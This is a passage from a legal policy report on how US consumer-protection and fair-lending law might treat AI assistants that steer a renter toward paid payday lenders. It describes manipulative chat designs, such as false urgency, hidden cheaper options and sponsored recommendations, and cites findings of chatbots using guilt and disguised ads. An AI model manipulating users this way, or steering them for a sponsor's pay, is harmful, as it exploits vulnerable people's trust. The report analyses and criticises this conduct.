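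The FTC alleged that Amazon used confusing screens to enrol millions of people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. It sued under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions. In September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing all the important terms. "This practice violates the plain text of ROSCA", he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025).

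Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion, while insisting that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The sum included $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. Amazon also had to remove a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The wording made people who were declining a subscription feel that they were turning down a gift, though it was not simply a lie, because free delivery was a real benefit of Prime.

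| Company | Design | Legal basis | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Karma | "Pre-approved" offers that lenders had not approved | FTC Act (deception) | $3 million |
| Epic Games, billing case | Confusing buttons that triggered purchases | FTC Act (unfairness) | $245 million |
| Epic Games, privacy case | Chat with strangers switched on by default for children | Children's privacy rule and FTC Act (unfairness) | $275 million |
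| Amazon | Confusing Prime enrolment and difficult cancellation | FTC Act and ROSCA | $2.5 billion |

Apart from the default chat setting, these cases involved a false claim, a hidden term or a charge that people had not agreed to. The renter, by contrast, would know the price and agree to the loan. To win, the FTC would have to extend the law to purchases people agreed to after the seller hid a cheaper alternative.

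The FTC's 2026 settlement with Express Scripts suggests that the current commission might be willing to try. The FTC had alleged that the company favoured insulin with high list prices, which earned larger rebates from manufacturers, over cheaper versions. Some patients paid more as a result. An app that ranks a credit union low because a payday lender pays it would be doing much the same thing. But the renter's loss is easier to avoid, because the renter can open another website, while patients cannot change their insurer's list of drugs. And because Express Scripts settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

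The FTC has had less success with a general rule. In 2024 it adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule requiring companies to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in July 2025, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) notes. The court found that the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. It did not rule that difficult cancellation was fair. Amazon's settlement imposes a similar duty, but only on Amazon. The narrow subscription rule the FTC is now considering could help people leave a cash-advance app that charges a monthly fee, but it would not help with a one-time payday loan.

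### The same tricks in a chat

Most of these designs have a counterpart in conversation. In the budgeting app, they might look like this:

| On a screen | In the renter's chat | When deception law would also apply |
|---|---|---|
| A pop-up that returns after the user closes it | The assistant mentions the lender again after the renter has said no | If the repeated message misleads |
| A countdown clock | "Apply in the next hour to get the money today" | If the deadline is false |
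| Praise just before the checkout | "It's smart to deal with this now", followed by the lender's name | Rarely |
| A box ticked in advance | A ready-made "Get instant cash" button under the reply | If the cash is not instant |
| A cheaper option in small grey type | The credit union in the last line, or only on request | If the reply implies that someone compared the options |

Urgency is the hardest of these to judge because the renter's deadline is real, unlike a shop's invented countdown clock. "You need the money by Friday" is true and relevant, and a helpful adviser might well say it. But it also favours the payday lender, which can pay today. The FTC would have a stronger case if the app used the deadline to promote its sponsor but never suggested asking the landlord for another week.

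Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 such designs, in five groups, in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, removed those that did not fit chatbots, and looked for examples of the rest. Several of the patterns apply directly to loans, including pressured selling, disguised ads and "selective framing", or answers that are true but incomplete.

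Some of their examples show how easily manipulative screen designs can be adapted to chat. When ChatGPT suggested a break after a long session, the button to continue was large and black, while the option to stop was plain text reading "This was helpful". ChatGPT has also ended replies with teasers that invite the user to ask for one more piece of information. In a budgeting app, the teaser could offer a way to get $500 by tonight.

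Some evidence suggests that pressure works in conversation. Joshi and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps, which simulate friendship or romance. When users tried to say goodbye, the apps appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out in 37% of cases, and such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. However, taking out a payday loan costs much more than staying in a chat, and people who use companion apps may be unusually attached to them.

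The list is a literature review with illustrations, so it cannot show how common the patterns are. Joshi and colleagues tried some prompts but warn that the answers may not be reproducible. They also report no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments. Luria went further in an interview for 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, saying that dark patterns shape interactions with "all the major AI chatbot interfaces". Checking that claim would require a systematic test of those chatbots.

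Joshi and colleagues recommend that operators label paid content and give it no design advantage, such as better placement or an easier path to purchase. The second recommendation goes beyond what deception law requires. It would rule out the budgeting app's "instant cash" button, even if labeled, unless the credit union also had a button.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Critics of this view reply that persuasion is lawful and that nobody can say where it turns into manipulation. Shops put profitable goods at eye level, and car dealers flatter their customers. The chatbot list gives the critics some support because it includes cute avatars and follow-up questions, which many users like. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of the patterns are harmless on their own and that their definition is wider than the legal one. If the FTC treated all 37 patterns as suspect, operators would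 have little idea what they could build.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), emphasise hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The two definitions can give different answers about the budgeting app. A clear "Sponsored" label makes the influence less hidden, but a panicked renter may still press the button without thinking. A judge applying either definition would still have to decide how much reflection is enough.

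The best reply is to measure manipulation's effects rather than define it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans a data-protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when the choice was neutral, about 26% when it used mild dark patterns (such as a recommended "accept" button and a less direct way to decline), and about 42% when it used aggressive ones. So more than half of those who accepted under the mild version would have refused under the neutral one. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that courts and regulators can use tests like these, which companies already run in private, to identify designs manipulative enough to be unlawful.

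In the researchers' second experiment, hiding information, asking confusing questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective, while "must act now" messages did not increase purchases. Hiding the credit union option may therefore harm the renter more than a pushy sentence about tonight's deadline. When the researchers used dark patterns, the plan's price did not affect whether people accepted it, so showing a 391% APR on the next screen might not deter the renter. Less educated people were also more susceptible to mild dark patterns. But the participants were offered a service they did not need, and people facing eviction may examine a loan more carefully or much less carefully.

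This approach does not fully answer the critics, because good advice changes behaviour too. A plain warning about rollovers might double the number of people who choose a credit union without being manipulative. The FTC would still have to prove that the design caused a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, so the measurement works better as evidence under the unfairness test than as a replacement for it.

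A chat also has no obvious neutral baseline. The FTC could propose a reply that lists the loans the renter can realistically get, with the total cost and speed of each, and suggests calling the landlord first. The operator would answer that a panicked renter won't read all that, and will leave for a search engine and click on the first payday lender.

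## The view that paid steering abuses the user's trust

A lender may have paid for what a reply contains, whether the reply lists every loan the renter could get or names just one. Consumer advocates, and the officials who ran the CFPB under President Biden, regard that payment as the main problem. In their view, a company that offers to help people choose a loan invites their trust, and it abuses that trust if it lets lenders pay to determine the answer. This can be unlawful even if every word is true and the design pressures no one.

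### What counts as abusive

The argument rests on the ban on "abusive" practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. Sheila Bair, who then chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress in 2007 that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard" and suggested "abusive" as a more flexible one.

The U.S. Code (2024) sets out two ways to break the ban. A company may not materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. It also may not take unreasonable advantage of any of these circumstances:

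- the consumer does not understand the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- the consumer is unable to protect their own interests in choosing or using the product;
- the consumer reasonably relies on the company to act in the consumer's interests.

The rule on interference covers little steering. It would apply to an assistant that obscured the $75 renewal fee, as staff at a check-cashing chain allegedly counted out money on top of the receipt to hide what customers had paid. But a cheaper credit union loan is not a term of the payday loan, so an assistant that leaves it out does not interfere with the renter's understanding of any term.

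The rule on unreasonable advantage is more promising. The CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* collects earlier cases, including one from 2015 in which the bureau accused a tax-preparation business of steering "cash-strapped and vulnerable customers" to high-cost loans without disclosing its financial interest in them. The bureau based that claim on the customers' inability to protect themselves. In a 2015 case against ITT, a for-profit college company, a federal court held that people can be unable to protect themselves relative to a much stronger company even if they have some theoretical way out. That holding weakens the reply an operator would make, that the renter can always open another website.

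The reliance ground fits the renter's case best. The CFPB does not have to prove, as it would for an unfair practice, that the injury was substantial or that the renter could not have avoided it. Even the renter who repays on time and loses $13 could therefore count. The operator's best defence to an unfairness claim, that the renter could have asked for something cheaper, is also weaker here, though the operator can still argue that relying on the first answer was unreasonable.

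### When a renter can expect loyalty

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) applied the reliance rule to lead generators and to comparison-shopping tools, including "websites, applications, or chatbots". The bureau concluded that these companies can break the law by favouring products that pay them more.

A company can create reliance through the role it plays. The bureau gave the example of a tool that "matches" people with products, using information they have supplied. The budgeting app does much the same when it names a lender after the renter describes their finances. A company can also create reliance through its claims, either by promising objectivity outright or by using softer language, such as finding the "right" offer or putting "consumers first". Bright Money's "best offer customized to your situation" would fit easily among the bureau's examples.

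The operator of a general assistant could fairly object that people rely on many services without supposing that anyone is looking after them. Drivers trust a map to be accurate, but they don't think the map company is working for them. A general assistant answers questions on everything and may mention a loan only in passing. The objection is much weaker for an app that calls itself a money coach. The ITT court also let a reliance claim proceed over financial-aid staff who had signed students up for loans, accepting that students could reasonably have relied on the staff even though they worked for the seller. Cleo might face the same argument when its assistant suggests a Cleo advance.

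The company must also have acted against the consumer's interests. The CFPB reasoned that an operator does not serve people when it steers them to more expensive or less favourable products because those products earn it more. That reasoning clearly applies if the renter could have joined a credit union in time, but the payment for steering is much harder to condemn if only the payday lender would have lent before Friday.

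Finally, the company must take unreasonable advantage of the reliance. The clearest sign is that a lender gets better treatment because it pays more. The bureau's policy statement also suggests asking whether the company would have gained the same benefit without the consumer's trust. If renters knew that a lender had bought its place in the answer, some would ignore the mention and the lender would presumably pay less for it, so the app earns the difference from misplaced trust.

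An operator faces less legal risk if it accepts fees but ignores them when choosing what to recommend, though it may still consider only lenders that pay. The CFPB warned that excluding lenders that don't pay is riskier when a service includes very few providers, which would make it riskiest when an assistant names only one.

### Bounties, targets and false matches

The bureau also described payment schemes that could be abusive. A company might send each borrower to whichever lender pays the highest fee (a "bounty"), or let lenders bid for borrowers with particular characteristics. In another example, a lender pays only if it gets at least 1,000 applications in 14 days, and on day 13 the company steers more people to it to reach the target. Two borrowers with identical finances could then get different recommendations because one asked ten days later.

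A false "match" is the example closest to an AI assistant. A tool asks people about their preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, which gives the impression that it will choose products based on those preferences. It then chooses them based on what the operator earns.

Credit Karma's app inside ChatGPT also offers to match people with loans, and its promise of loans "that truly fit their needs" would help to show reliance. Whether its matches are false would depend on how it ranks them. In a hypothetical example, lender A would approve 80% of members like the renter and pays the comparison service $60 per loan, while lender B, which is cheaper for the borrower, would approve 75% and pays $20. Each application is then worth 0.80 × $60 = $48 to the service if it goes to lender A, and 0.75 × $20 = $15 if it goes to lender B. A service that gave some weight to revenue could put lender A first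 and still truthfully tell the renter that approval was likely. An investigator would need to see the ranking formula. The renter may also have trusted ChatGPT while Credit Karma earned the fee, which matters because the act requires reliance on a company it covers.

The CFPB excluded advertising that is clearly separate from a tool's results, such as a banner. A labelled ad beneath a ChatGPT answer would probably qualify for this exclusion if ChatGPT did not present it as a recommendation, but a sponsored sentence inside the answer probably would not. The bureau's examples of steering include options marked "featured" because a lender has paid for better placement, so a label might defeat a claim of deception but would not necessarily defeat a claim of abusiveness.

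### The lender that could pay the most

The main precedent on paid ranking is the CFPB's case against D and D Marketing, a California company trading as T3Leads. According to the CFPB's *Complaint for Violations of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010* (2015), T3Leads bought loan applications from websites and sold them to payday and installment lenders, among others. It offered each application to one buyer after another through an automated "ping tree", ordered mainly by how much each buyer would pay.

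Many of the buyers were lenders organised by Native American tribes or under foreign law, which typically claimed immunity from state regulation. They usually charged borrowers more, so they could pay more for applications and outbid other lenders. Some of the websites suggested they would find people the best rates. But within seconds, an applicant landed on the highest bidder's page, without learning that T3Leads was involved.

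A payday lender that expects $375 in fees from the renter can likewise pay much more for an introduction than a credit union that expects $62. If lenders bid for a place in an assistant's answer, the lender with the worst loan for the renter may well win.

In *CFPB v. D and D Marketing et al* (2016), T3Leads asked the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California to dismiss the case, arguing that borrowers could read the real terms on the lender's website. Judge Philip Gutierrez refused, saying that "no amount of disclosure at the back-end" could undo the contradiction with what borrowers had been told earlier. In the same court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. D and D Marketing, Inc* (2019), T3Leads settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to pay $1 million in damages and a $3 million penalty. The order also bars the company and two of its executives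 from lead generation for most loans above 36% APR.

The case is good support for the idea that bidding can send borrowers to expensive lenders, but it does not establish that they were entitled to loyalty. The original abusiveness claim concerned borrowers' lack of understanding, not their reliance, and the judge's remarks on disclosure came in a discussion of unfairness. No court tested the CFPB's allegations either, because the judge had to assume they were true at the dismissal stage and the case then settled.

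The bureau's 2021 case against SettleIT, a debt-settlement company, is closer on that point. SettleIT told customers that it would work only in their interests, but the CFPB alleged that it hid its ties to some of their creditors and settled the debts owed to those creditors first. FindKnowDo's *Company Settles CFPB Charges for Steering Consumers toward High-Cost Loans* describes a further allegation that SettleIT steered customers toward expensive loans from its affiliates. But this case also ended in a settlement, and SettleIT had expressly promised loyalty, which the budgeting app may never do.

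### After the CFPB withdrew its guidance

In May 2025, the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the steering circular and the policy statement on abusive practices. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Vought explained that the bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. He wrote that much past guidance had departed from the law, but he identified no error in the circular. He described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

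The 2010 act did not change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) told consumer lawyers that they could still use the withdrawn documents' reasoning, because guidance had never bound the courts and was only as persuasive as its analysis. That seems right, but it also means that a judge who finds the circular unconvincing can ignore it. A lawyer who cites it must now admit that the bureau no longer relies on it.

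Courts continue to enforce the ban. In November 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a mortgage payment company had engaged in deceptive and abusive practices, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms lower court’s ruling in favor of CFPB* (2025). The decision is not binding precedent. The CFPB has cut back its enforcement, so state attorneys general are now more likely than the bureau to bring a steering case under the act.

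The CFPB could still narrow the ban. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) reported in July that the bureau was considering a rule to clarify which practices are unfair, deceptive or abusive, with the first step planned for November. A definition that required an express promise of loyalty would largely exempt the budgeting app.

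### Would disclosure be enough?

Critics argue that the app need only disclose the payment and let people decide. This argument has some legal support. If the assistant says "We put this lender first because it pays us", the renter has less reason to rely on the app to act in their interest, and a court might well reject the claim.

Most disclosures are vaguer than that. A renter who reads "We may receive compensation from partners" does not learn that the payment changed the answer or that a credit union might charge $62. Some experiments have also found that people do not discount advice enough after learning about a conflict of interest. A renter who becomes suspicious still has to find the better loan before Friday. A disclosure that named the cheaper loan would solve most of these problems, but the lender would then have little reason to keep paying for the recommendation.

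Before the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders often paid brokers more for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate. The Federal Reserve considered requiring brokers to disclose this more clearly but abandoned the idea after testing it on consumers. It banned the practice instead, starting in 2011. Congress wrote a similar ban into the law that created the CFPB because, in the words of a congressional report, such payments might encourage brokers to "steer consumers to higher-cost and more abusive mortgages".

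The current rule bars anyone from paying a mortgage broker or loan officer an amount that depends on the loan's terms, such as its interest rate, though the payment can be a percentage of the amount borrowed. A broker also cannot collect fees from both the borrower and the lender on the same loan. Because different lenders can still pay a broker different amounts, a separate provision forbids steering a borrower to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. Brokers can comply by showing borrowers suitable options from a significant number of the lenders they work with, including the loan with the lowest rate and the one with the lowest upfront fees.

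The rule covers only loans secured by a home, so it does not protect the renter, but it could be a model for a similar rule for assistants. If each lender paid the budgeting app 20% of its charges, the app would earn $75 from a payday loan renewed four times and about $12 from the credit-union loan. If each lender paid a flat $20 fee instead, the app would have no financial reason to prefer the payday loan. But if the credit union paid nothing, the app would still have a reason to leave out the credit union's loan, so the rule would also need to require the assistant to show the cheapest suitable loan.

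Mortgage lenders complain that the rule prevents a loan officer from accepting less pay to match a competitor's offer. Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) reported in January that the CFPB was considering rescinding the rule. If it did, the ban that Congress passed would remain in the statute.

### Whether companies had fair warning

Critics also say that nobody can tell what "abusive" means until the government sues. The Bank Policy Institute (2023), which represents large banks, complained that the CFPB's policy statement gave dictionary definitions of "unreasonable" without listing factors that would make an advantage unreasonable. The bureau has also changed its policy repeatedly. In 2020 it limited its use of the ban on abusive practices without clarifying what the ban covers, as the law firm Akerman noted at the time. It dropped those limits in 2021, issued the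 policy statement in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025.

Judge Gutierrez rejected a similar objection from T3Leads. The court reasoned that the statute itself defines "abusive", that businesses can be expected to study the laws that govern them, and that a law can give fair notice and still leave some close calls. But the judge also relied on the CFPB's "ample guidance". The bureau has since withdrawn its guidance on steering and on the meaning of "abusive", so an operator sued today could make a better argument than T3Leads did.

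The argument would help some operators more than others. A company has little reason to be surprised by a lawsuit if it advertises impartial advice while its system prompt favours the highest-paying lender. The complaint is more reasonable from a company whose formula gives a small weight to the fees lenders pay it, alongside the loan's price and the odds of approval. Congress or the CFPB could address that complaint by stating plainly that payment must not affect the order of loans in a personal recommendation.

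### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars want a broader duty that would not depend on proving reliance in each case. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), argued that some online companies should owe their users duties similar to those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposed barring companies from using people's data, or designing services, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). Senator Brian Schatz has proposed a duty of loyalty for online services in the Data Care Act.

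The idea has precedents in finance. Investment advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. That duty protects people with savings to invest, but an app that suggests loans generally owes no such duty to a renter looking for $500.

A fiduciary duty would bar the budgeting app's operator from favouring a lender for money without the renter's informed consent. The operator could not defend itself by saying it had never promised to be impartial. The duty would have less effect if the bias came only from the training data, since nobody would have been disloyal. In that case the renter would instead need a duty of care, requiring the operator to check its assistant's advice with reasonable skill.

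Lina Khan was one of the idea's main critics before she chaired the FTC. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), she and David Pozen argued that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them. They were writing mainly about social media, but the objection applies to any assistant that depends on lenders' fees. A duty that left that business largely unchanged would achieve little. But a strict duty would lead some operators to stop their assistants from discussing loans at all, and the renter would lose the good advice along with the bad. A narrower duty, covering only recommendations that a lender has paid for, would give operators less reason to do that.

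## The view that steering can be unlawful discrimination

Civil rights groups argue that fair lending law already forbids an assistant from sending a renter to a payday lender because of race, even if no lender paid for the recommendation. A duty that covered only paid recommendations would not help that renter. The groups compare what the assistant told people in the same financial position. Suppose it tells a white renter about a credit union, but tells a Black renter with the same income, debts and deadline only about a payday lender. The company may have broken the law even if both answers were accurate and nobody pressured either renter.

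Groups that hold this view include the Legal Defense Fund, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the NCLC. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) quotes Odette Williamson of the NCLC as saying that credit discrimination continues and sometimes takes "new and disguised" forms now that financial products use AI.

### Redlining, reverse redlining and steering

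Redlining means refusing to lend in a neighbourhood, or avoiding it when advertising and opening branches, because of its residents' race. Reverse redlining means targeting such a neighbourhood with unusually bad loans. Fair lending lawyers use "steering" to mean directing someone to a worse product because of a protected trait such as race, whether or not the company earns more from it. When a company uses data or algorithms to withhold good offers from a protected group, or to send it worse ones, critics call it digital redlining.

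Two federal discrimination statutes apply to lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one. It does not cover an unsecured $500 loan to pay the rent, so the renter would have to rely mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all consumer credit. Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination based on sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

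ECOA applies to "creditors". For the main bans on discrimination, the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the act, defines that word to include companies that regularly refer people to lenders or choose lenders for them. A company whose budgeting app regularly names lenders fits that description well. The operator of a general assistant that occasionally mentions a loan has a better argument that it is not a creditor.

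Lawyers can prove discrimination by showing disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. In a disparate impact case, the borrower first identifies the practice and the disparity it causes between groups. The company can then defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the borrower can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would also meet that need.

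Disparate impact matters for AI because the borrower does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. It could therefore apply to a model that steers some groups toward payday lenders only because of its training data. Deception law and a duty of loyalty would probably not cover this bias.

### Countrywide and Wells Fargo

The Justice Department brought the two best-known steering cases after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2011 it reached a $335 million settlement with Countrywide, a mortgage lender that Bank of America had bought. The department alleged that more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more or received worse loans than non-Hispanic white borrowers with similar credit. According to the department, Countrywide had placed more than 10,000 of them in subprime loans while similar white borrowers got prime ones.

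Wells Fargo settled similar claims in July 2012 for at least $175 million, including $125 million for borrowers and $50 million for down payment assistance in affected areas. The department alleged that about 4,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers who had used brokers got subprime loans when similar white borrowers got prime ones, and that about 30,000 paid higher fees or rates. In Chicago in 2007, a Black customer borrowing $300,000 through a broker paid on average $2,937 more in fees than a similar white customer. Neither lender admitted the allegations, and no court tested the statistics at trial.

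Both lenders had given brokers and staff a lot of freedom over which loan to offer and how much to charge, and brokers could earn more from costlier loans. Because the department could compare thousands of loan files, it did not need to find a written instruction to treat Black borrowers worse. An operator creates a similar risk if it lets a model choose which lender to name and earns more from some lenders than from others.

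The comparison would be harder to make for an assistant. Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, but Regulation B generally bars other lenders from asking about it, so the budgeting app probably has no such records. Investigators would have to estimate users' race or send their own matched enquiries. They might also find less direct evidence of intent. In Baltimore's separate case against Wells Fargo, former employees swore that colleagues had called subprime loans in Black neighbourhoods "ghetto loans", but there may be no such witnesses if a model chooses the lender.

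### Who sees which ad

The first big federal case about an algorithm that sorts offers concerned housing ads on Facebook. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged the company under the Fair Housing Act in March 2019, and the Justice Department sued and settled in June 2022. The Justice Department objected to tools that let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Facebook's delivery algorithm, which could skew the audience by race or sex even if the advertiser had not asked for that.

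Meta paid a penalty of only $115,054, then the maximum under the act, but it also had to change the algorithm. By the end of 2023, it had to reduce the gap between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it to 10% or less for 81% of the covered housing ads when measured by estimated race, and for about 92% when measured by sex. The settlement shows that a company can measure and reduce this kind of skew without knowing each user's race for certain, though it does not set a legal precedent.

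The second case is closer to the choice between a payday lender and a credit union. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia in February 2025, alleging that its delivery algorithm disproportionately showed for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Princeton researchers had found this pattern even when advertisers chose neutral audiences. The article's author used to work for the organisation leading the lawsuit.

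In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let the case proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She held that a breach of the District's civil rights law can also breach its consumer protection law. She found that the group had tied the disparity to a specific practice, as a disparate impact claim requires. Meta also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The judge rejected that defence at this stage because the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering rather than the content of the ads.

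The order is useful to borrowers but limited. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and she barely discussed whether Meta had a good business reason for the disparity. The order is also a trial court's ruling, so other courts need not follow it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

Both Meta cases apply most directly to the ads below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's system, which matches ads to the conversation, could show credit-union ads to one group and ads for expensive personal loans to another, even if no advertiser wanted that. The cases are harder to apply to the answer itself, because a reply to one person lacks the defined audience that an ad has to measure against.

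### Earnest's models

The Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. Campbell alleged that Earnest's models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One model used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which counted against many Black and Hispanic applicants, whatever their own record. Earnest also used "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants automatically, including people without at least a green card.

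According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Earnest also failed to test its models for disparate impact. An operator that never checks whom its assistant sends to payday lenders might therefore face legal trouble in Massachusetts. But Earnest made decisions about its own loans, while the budgeting app only recommends other companies' loans. No judge ruled on the claims either, because Earnest agreed to an assurance of discontinuance, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order.

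Campbell relied on both ECOA and the state's consumer protection act, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. Nine months later, the CFPB removed disparate impact from its ECOA rule.

### People who have not applied yet

ECOA's text protects an "applicant", and a renter who asks an assistant for help has not yet applied to a lender. Federal regulators closed part of this gap in 1975 by banning statements that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. Without such a ban, a lender could post a sign offering credit only to people under 65 and argue that ECOA did not protect anyone who saw the sign and never applied.

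The CFPB relied on the ban on discouragement when it sued Townstone Financial, a small Chicago mortgage lender, in 2020. On a radio show that promoted the company, its staff had called weekends on the city's South Side "hoodlum weekend", among other remarks. The CFPB said such remarks would discourage Black people from applying. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2023 because ECOA mentions only applicants. In July 2024, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and held that the ban was consistent with the act.

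Townstone then settled for $105,000. Under new leadership in 2025, the CFPB asked the judge to cancel the settlement and return the money, but the judge refused. The appeals court's decision still stands, so fair lending law can apply before anyone fills in an application. The court did not decide whether Townstone's remarks were discouraging. It also recognised the CFPB's broad power over this part of the rule, which the bureau cited when it narrowed the ban in 2026.

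### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, took effect on 21 July. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Under the new rule, the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral practice that works as a proxy for a protected trait can still break the rule, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that trait.

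The CFPB argued mainly from the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some employment laws, partly because those laws refer to the effects of a company's actions. The CFPB found no such language in ECOA. It added that lenders might consider race when setting policies just to avoid lawsuits, and that doing so could violate the Constitution.

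Opponents reply that the Supreme Court read similar language on discrimination more broadly in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), its first disparate impact case. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The report is unusually direct evidence of what Congress wanted, but the current Supreme Court gives much more weight to a law's text than to its history. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, says the Court may well agree with the CFPB.

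Some commenters had told the CFPB that borrowers need disparate impact claims against AI models because intent is so hard to prove. The CFPB answered that the law still forbids proxies, and that disparate impact claims could burden AI developers whose models might help more people get credit. The concern about burdening developers is fair, but the ban on proxies does not help much if a model has learned a proxy from its training data and nobody at the company intended it.

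The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouragement. It now covers only words and images that a creditor knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The old commentary also covered "acts or practices". The new commentary says that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people the message was not meant for. Under that reading, an operator would not break the ban just by showing credit-union offers to one group and not to another. The CFPB acknowledged that some groups may miss out on advertising as a result.

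NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* predicts that lenders will advertise good loans to a chosen audience and steer protected groups to subprime ones. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations raised a similar concern when they sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule* reported their argument that the rule would force minority communities to rely on high-cost lenders. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination, so they could also lose business under the rule.

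The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and both sides must finish filing their written arguments by 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The CFPB's new rule applies until a court decides otherwise. Borrowers can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA itself, but they would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the act.

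### States that still look at effects

The CFPB's rule affects unsecured personal loans more than mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. For a $500 loan, the renter would have to rely on state law for such a claim.

The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in 2025, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but these laws may not all cover unintended effects. Some apply only to lenders,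 so they would not cover the budgeting app.

The District of Columbia law behind the Meta case offers another route because it covers businesses that serve the public, not only lenders. Its protected traits include source of income and place of residence, which federal lending law does not generally protect.

### Poverty is not a protected trait

Lenders can lawfully refuse people who earn too little or owe too much, or charge them more. An assistant can likewise suggest different loans to people with different incomes. Wu and colleagues found that models treated sponsors differently depending on users' apparent income, but that alone would not violate ECOA. The renter who is $500 short is financially vulnerable, but the act does not protect people for being short of money.

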